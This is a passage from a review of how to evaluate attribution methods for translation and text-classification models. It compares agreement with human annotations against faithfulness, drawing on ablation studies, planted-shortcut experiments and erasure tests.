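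Manna and colleagues switched off several heads at once, and in their experiment attention was a much better guide to which heads matter. They took sentence pairs that differ only in "he" or "she" and ranked the heads of three translation language models by how much attention each gave to the English pronoun while the model wrote the word for a profession. They then set the output of the top heads to zero and checked whether the model switched the gender of the article, for example from "la" to "il" in Italian. The ranges below cover Italian, French and Spanish.

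| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine to masculine | Masculine to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct 7B | 4–6 of 1,024 | 74–79% | 4–10% |
| GemmaX2 9B | 12–17 of 672 | 50–52% | 5–8% |
| TowerPlus 9B | 7–16 of 672 | 19–28% | 1% |

Switching off as many as 20 random heads had almost no effect, so the heads that attended to "she" mattered as a group, at least in TowerInstruct and GemmaX2.

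When Manna and colleagues replaced "he" with a neutral pronoun, the three models produced the masculine 73% to 93% of the time. Because the masculine is the default, a model that loses the information in "he" will usually still produce it, so the few changes from masculine to feminine don't show that the models fail to use "he". For the same reason, an attribution that highlights "he" may be plausible even if the model would have produced "il" without it.

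These results are compatible with some heads having high attention but no effect. Manna and colleagues removed everything the heads contributed, not just their attention to the pronoun, along with the heads likely to substitute for them. The gender cue was in the same sentence as the pronoun, so their results may not carry over to antecedents in earlier sentences. A stricter control would switch off heads that attend strongly to some other word, since randomly chosen heads may do very little in any sentence.

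*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes removing heads as the strongest available method for establishing causes inside neural networks. It also warns that removing heads may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and that one head may have several functions. Both warnings also apply to forced attention.

### Weighting heads by the effect of removing text

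The studies above test whether heads matter to the output. One can also use measured effects to decide which heads to trust as attributions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head $h$ a weight $\theta_h$ and score a piece of text $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\,\alpha_h(s)$$

where $\alpha_h(s)$ is the head's attention to $s$, averaged over the words of the output. To learn the weights, they hide random halves of the input and record how much the probability of the model's original output changes. They then choose the weights whose scores best predict these changes. Human marks play no part.

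Suppose one head gives "rapport" an attention weight of 0.8 and "son" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The plain average slightly favours "rapport", with 0.45 against 0.40. If the second head predicts the effects of hiding text much better, the learned weights for the two heads might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives scores of 0.17 for "rapport" and 0.64 for "son". These scores would disagree with a translator who marked only "rapport", but they would better describe the effect of hiding either word.

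Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on language models that answer questions and summarise text, and on one that reasons step by step before answering. On new examples, they hid the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured the fall in the output's probability. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of hiding random sets of text. On these tests, the learned weights consistently gave better attributions than averaged attention or gradients. Averaged attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft.

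The learned weights did about as well as a method that hides text at least 32 times for every new example. Learning them required roughly 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new output took less than half the time of a single run. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself, so users may not need to repeat the training for every kind of text. However, the tests used the same kind of removal as the training, which may favour this method over averaged attention and gradients.

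A high weight means that a head's attention helps to predict which words influence the output, not that the head itself influences it. The inert heads that Mąka and colleagues found could therefore still be useful for prediction. If other heads pass on the antecedent's gender, an inert head that attends to the antecedent correctly identifies a word that matters, even though changing the head has no effect. But a head that matters for choosing the pronoun may be a poor guide to the relevant words if the vectors it reads already mix information from several words.

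Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test translation. Researchers could learn the weights for a context-aware translation model by hiding parts of the context, then compare each head's weight with how well it agrees with SCAT marks. This would show whether the heads that agree best with translators also best indicate what the model relies on.

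## Why agreement with human marks need not reveal what caused the output

An attribution is faithful if it identifies the words that the model relied on, but an agreement score only compares it with the words that people marked. Agreement is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the same words as people do, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what people think a model should do. An explanation has to describe what the model did, including when it was wrong.

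A simple formula shows how little the score reveals by itself. Suppose that a translator marks one word in each example and the attribution picks one. In a share $f$ of the examples, the attribution picks the word that the model relied on. In the rest, its choice has nothing to do with the model and falls on the marked word with probability $g$, perhaps because the method favours nouns. If the model relies on the marked word in a share $r$ of the examples, and none of this is correlated, then

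$$\text{agreement} = f\,r + (1-f)\,g$$

Very different situations can produce the same score:

| | $r$ | $f$ | $g$ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, poor method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Weaker model, perfect method | 0.6 | 1 | any | 0.60 |
| Any model, method that ignores it | any | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A low score is just as ambiguous. Agreement of 0.30 could mean that the model relies on the marked words in only 30% of the examples and the attribution method is perfect. It could also mean that the model always relies on them and the method is useless. A developer who has only the score can't tell whether to repair the model or replace the method.

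### Four ways agreement and faithfulness come apart

A model that defaults to "il" whenever it fails to determine the gender will produce the right pronoun in the report example. An attribution that highlights "rapport" then matches the translator's marks, even though "rapport" had no effect on the choice. A faithful attribution would show that no context word mattered, but most attributions cannot show this because of how they are built, as with attention weights, which always add up to one.

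Defaults of this kind can account for a large share of correct translations. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tested translation into Italian with sentence pairs that differ only in "he" or "she". A pair counts as correct only if the noun for the person's profession has the right gender in both translations. The small translation model OPUS-MT got 70.1% of masculine nouns right on the general test, but only 6.1% of the pairs. Two larger models, NLLB-200 and mBART, got 30.2% and 38.5% of the pairs right.

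For professions held mostly by men, OPUS-MT wrote the masculine correctly in 77.3% of the sentences with "he". The published breakdown implies that it got both the "he" and "she" versions right in only about 2% of the pairs. So for nearly all of its correct masculine nouns, changing "he" to "she" did not produce a correct feminine one. An attribution that highlighted "he" would have matched what any annotator would mark, even though the pronoun rarely decided the gender.

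A model can also use the pronoun as a cue and still have a masculine default. In their 2026 study of language models, Manna and colleagues found that TowerPlus got the most pairs right, between 64% and 87% depending on the target language, but also had the strongest masculine default when the pronoun was neutral. Whether "he" caused the masculine noun therefore depends on the comparison. Changing "he" to "she" usually changes the noun, while changing it to "they" usually doesn't. It is hard to judge an attribution for "he" without specifying which change it is meant to predict.

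Agreement can also mislead when several words carry the same gender, as "son" and "rapport" do. If a translator marks only "rapport" and the model uses only "son", an attribution that correctly highlights "son" gets an F1 of 0, and one that wrongly highlights "rapport" gets 1. Both words are good reasons for "il", but the difference matters if the context changes. If the report belonged to several people, the French would be "leur rapport", and "leur" has the same form for both genders. A model that depended on "son" would then lose its gender cue, and a developer who had trusted the attribution to "rapport" would not expect this.

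A model can sometimes translate correctly without the context because of what it learned in training. Suppose the previous sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower and the next one is "It opened in 1889 and is named after Gustave Eiffel." The French pronoun is "elle" because "tour" is feminine, and a translator would mark "tour". But a model trained on a lot of text about Paris could identify the tower from the date and the name, and write "elle" without using the earlier sentence. A faithful attribution would then give "tour" a low score, even though it is the correct justification for "elle".

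The remaining case is a mistake whose cause no translator would give as a reason. In July 2026, Manna and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence in which a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". It wrote "la governante", a feminine noun, as it had in a test in March 2025. The likely cause is the word "housekeeper", since most housekeepers are women. Annotators would mark "he", so an attribution that correctly pointed to "housekeeper" would look wrong. When the researchers changed "he" to "she", ChatGPT kept "la governante" but added the pronoun "lei" ("she") later in the sentence. The English pronoun therefore seems to have affected the translation but not the noun, and an attribution computed for the whole sentence could hide this. In the similar case of the rugby score that became "26:00", the most informative attribution was also one of the least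 plausible.

A model can also produce a correct translation by using input that nobody would mark. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studies models that translate English speech into three Romance languages, where words describing the speaker often show gender. Its attributions indicate that the models often rely on the word "I", because the speaker's voice carries information about gender. Someone marking a written transcript would have no reason to choose "I", which is written the same way for every speaker. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from paired sentences because it comes from attributions rather than from changing the input.

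### Planting the cause in advance

One can test which methods are faithful by training a model whose output is known to depend on particular words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for models that classify film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or not. They added made-up words to copies of some training examples and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, the made-up word "#0" always marks a review as negative and "#1" always marks it as positive. In a harder version, the word determines the label only if another made-up word is also present. In a third, both words appear and their order determines the label.

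The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test examples where only the planted words predicted the label, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The planted words must therefore have determined the answers, so a faithful attribution should rank them first.

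The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted in short film reviews. Only the top word counts for the single-word rule, and the top two count for the others. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.

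| Method | BERT: one word / with second word / order | LSTM: one word / with second word / order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gradient, average of components | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

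(For integrated gradients, the blank input is the mask token in BERT and zeros in the LSTM.)

In BERT, measuring the length of the gradient identifies nearly every planted word. Averaging the components of the same gradient identifies fewer than half, because positive and negative components cancel out. Such a small technical choice can determine whether an attribution is useful, and readers can't tell from a highlighted sentence which method was used.

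The planted words also show how scoring against human marks could favor the wrong method. These words mean nothing to a reader, so no annotator would mark them as the reason a review is negative. A method that correctly ranked "#0" first would therefore score lower against an annotator's marks than one that highlighted "boring".

A good result does not always carry over to another model or a slightly different rule. Gradient × input is perfect for the LSTM with one planted word but drops to 0.35 on longer reviews when a second word is needed. Gradient length works well for BERT but finds only about half of the planted pairs in the LSTM. The BERT result is mildly encouraging for PECoRe, which uses gradient length in transformers, but Bastings and colleagues tested only English classifiers and trained each model once. Their planted rules are also cleaner than most natural cues, because the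 label always matches the complete rule.

The same design would suit translation. One could plant a made-up word in the English context to determine whether "you" becomes "tu" or "vous", train a model on a mixture of altered and ordinary text, and check which attribution methods find the word. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that receive documents, using four scenarios in which the model's use of the context is known in advance. It tests whether an explanation gives priority to words from the right document, and whether the highlighted words help predict if the model used the context or what it learned in training.

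### When the model has already learned the content

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested a situation like the Eiffel Tower example. They trained a copy of each of three open language models on cybersecurity texts. They gave the original models and the copies 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the texts used to train the copies and three from texts left out of that training. An original model may need all six passages, but its copy has already learned the content of three.

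Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods. Three of them score a passage by how it affects the probability of the answer, and their scores fell after the extra training. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal vectors instead, and its scores changed only slightly.

The order of the passages changed a great deal under every method. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement between each original model and its copy was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest figures are close to chance. The new knowledge may have changed the passages' scores drastically, or the rankings may have been unstable to begin with. Training another copy on unrelated texts would help distinguish these explanations.

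Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to predict whether each passage came from the training texts. The best result was 52%, where random guessing would get 50%. The attributions, at least as adapted, could not tell passages the model had been trained on from new ones.

Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful because they think a passage should get credit if its content supports the correct answer, even if the model has also learned that content. On a stricter view, the low scores may be accurate, because if the model gives the same answer without a passage, its output does not depend on that passage. The experiment is valuable on either view because it shows that a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it is relevant but the model can give the same answer without it. Annotators would mark a relevant passage whether or not the output depends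 on it, so an attribution's agreement with them could fall as models learn more, even if the quality of the method does not change.

The usual faithfulness tests would not reveal the problem, because they also remove text. If a method gives a passage a low score because removing it changes nothing, a test that removes the passage will confirm the score. Neither the method nor the test can show whether the model ignored the passage or read it and had the same information from elsewhere.

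That other source can also be in the context. In the original version of the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the passage that the method TracLLM ranked first alone recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing it lost only 25% of the gain, because the other passages could largely replace it. "Son" and "rapport" can replace each other in the same way.

### Measuring both on the same examples

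Two studies from 2020 measured human agreement and faithfulness side by side. In their benchmark *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues used two erasure tests that later research has often adopted. If $m(x)$ is the probability that a model gives its original answer for input $x$, and $r$ is now the set of words that an explanation selects, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

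Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the selected words reduces the probability, so higher scores are better. Sufficiency measures how much keeping only those words reduces it, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives "il" a probability of 0.80 in the report example. Removing "rapport" lowers the probability only to 0.75, because "son" remains, and keeping "rapport" as the only context word gives 0.70. An explanation that selects "rapport" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.10. "Rapport" hardly matters by the comprehensiveness test, although it is nearly enough by itself. If removing both "rapport" and "son" lowers the probability to 0.35, an explanation that selects both has a comprehensiveness of 0.45.

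For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures agreement with human marks, followed by comprehensiveness. The model was BERT-based for all five datasets.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
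| Fact-checking | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.244 / 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

On film reviews, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, the ranking of the three methods by agreement with people is the exact reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. On inference between sentences, the two rankings are the same. On the commonsense questions, random scores agree with the annotators better than LIME's do, yet removing the words that LIME ranks highest lowers the model's confidence three times as much as removing random words.

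The formula at the start of this section gives one explanation for the reversals. Agreement rises with faithfulness, $f$, at a rate of $r - g$, where $r$ is the share of examples in which the model relies on the marked word and $g$ is the share in which an unfaithful attribution happens to land on it. More faithful methods will therefore agree more with people when $r$ is greater than $g$, and less when it is smaller. Because the relationship between plausibility and faithfulness depends on the model and the task, we should not expect it to be fixed.

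LIME may have an advantage on the comprehensiveness test because both work by hiding words. But this cannot explain why attention agrees with people better than gradients do on four of the five datasets, yet does worse than gradients on comprehensiveness on all five.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared nine versions of attribution methods on three tasks and three kinds of network. To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of ten percentage points, starting with the highest-scoring words, and recorded how fast performance fell. They found that a model could score high on either faithfulness or agreement with people without scoring high on the other, and concluded that the two are separate properties. For instance, the transformer's attributions agreed best with human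 marks, but a simpler convolutional network had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine methods.

Their results do, though, give some support to using plausibility to choose between methods. Gradient methods did best on faithfulness, and those that used the length of the gradient also agreed best with people. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study with a similar pattern in large language models, where attributions were more faithful than the models' own explanations and also closer to human marks. Agreement and faithfulness can therefore occur together, and perhaps often do when a model has learned to solve a task as people would, but confirming this requires measuring faithfulness.

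Recent evaluations generally measure faithfulness separately from agreement with human annotators. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses a separate set of scores for each. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness to the reader as complementary qualities.

### What agreement is still good for

Human marks can still help find faults in models when there is independent evidence that the attribution method is faithful. If a planted-word test put $f$ at 0.99, an agreement of 0.60 would mean that the model relied on the marked word in about 60% of examples. Researchers could then check the other 40% for stereotypes, copied formats and pronouns linked to the wrong noun. However, $f$ would be measured on planted words, and the method might be less faithful on natural cues.

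Bastings and colleagues have this kind of debugging in mind. They mention earlier research in which models that judged film reviews largely ignored the text when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A developer with a trustworthy attribution method could discover this and remove the ratings from the training data. The developer would notice the problem because the attributions disagreed with what they expected a model to use.

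Plausible highlights can also help readers of a translation regardless of what the model did. An editor checking "il" needs to find the noun it refers to, and highlighting "rapport" helps even if the model chose "il" by default. Trinh and colleagues describe an existing distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports an output, and contributive attribution, which finds text that influenced it. Human marks are a reasonable standard for corroborative attribution. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for systems that answer questions with citations, where a citation is faithful only if the document causally contributed to the answer.

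The translators' marks are also closer to corroboration than to a record of what caused their choices, because the reasons people give for a choice are not always what led them to it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. Comparing a model's attribution with a translator's marks may therefore mean comparing one uncertain account of a decision with another.

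Usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet every explanation would misrepresent how the system reached its answer. For translation, this suggests presenting plausible highlights as a way to help users check the output, without implying that they show how the model produced it.

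### Faults in the tests of faithfulness

Defenders of human marks can fairly point out that erasure tests have problems too. The tests produce unnatural text, and their results depend on how one removes the words. When Bastings and colleagues used LIME to find pairs of planted words in short reviews, BERT's score was 0.88 if they replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token, but 0.62 if they used the mask token. They suggest that BERT had seen the unknown-word token while learning the task, but not the mask token.

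Atanasova and colleagues mention earlier findings that models can stay confident when an input is reduced to a few words that look like nonsense to people. For scores between 0 and 1, *Disagreeing Rationales* shrinks each word's vector in proportion to its score instead of deleting the word. This avoids gaps in the text, but the model wasn't trained on shrunken vectors either.

Different attribution methods can also disagree completely. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle. Someone who suspected that the model reacted to actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. Using human marks to settle the dispute would favour whichever method matched the annotator's idea of a good reason.

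Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails when "son" and "rapport" carry the same gender, because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, so they think it is unproductive to keep finding counterexamples and more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

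Pronouns whose gender depends on a single word in the context would be a manageable place to start for context-aware translation. One could replace that word with a noun of the other gender and measure how much the pronoun's probability changes. One could then check whether the attribution method had given the original word a high score where the change is large and a low score where it is small. The test would include both the model's correct translations and its mistakes.
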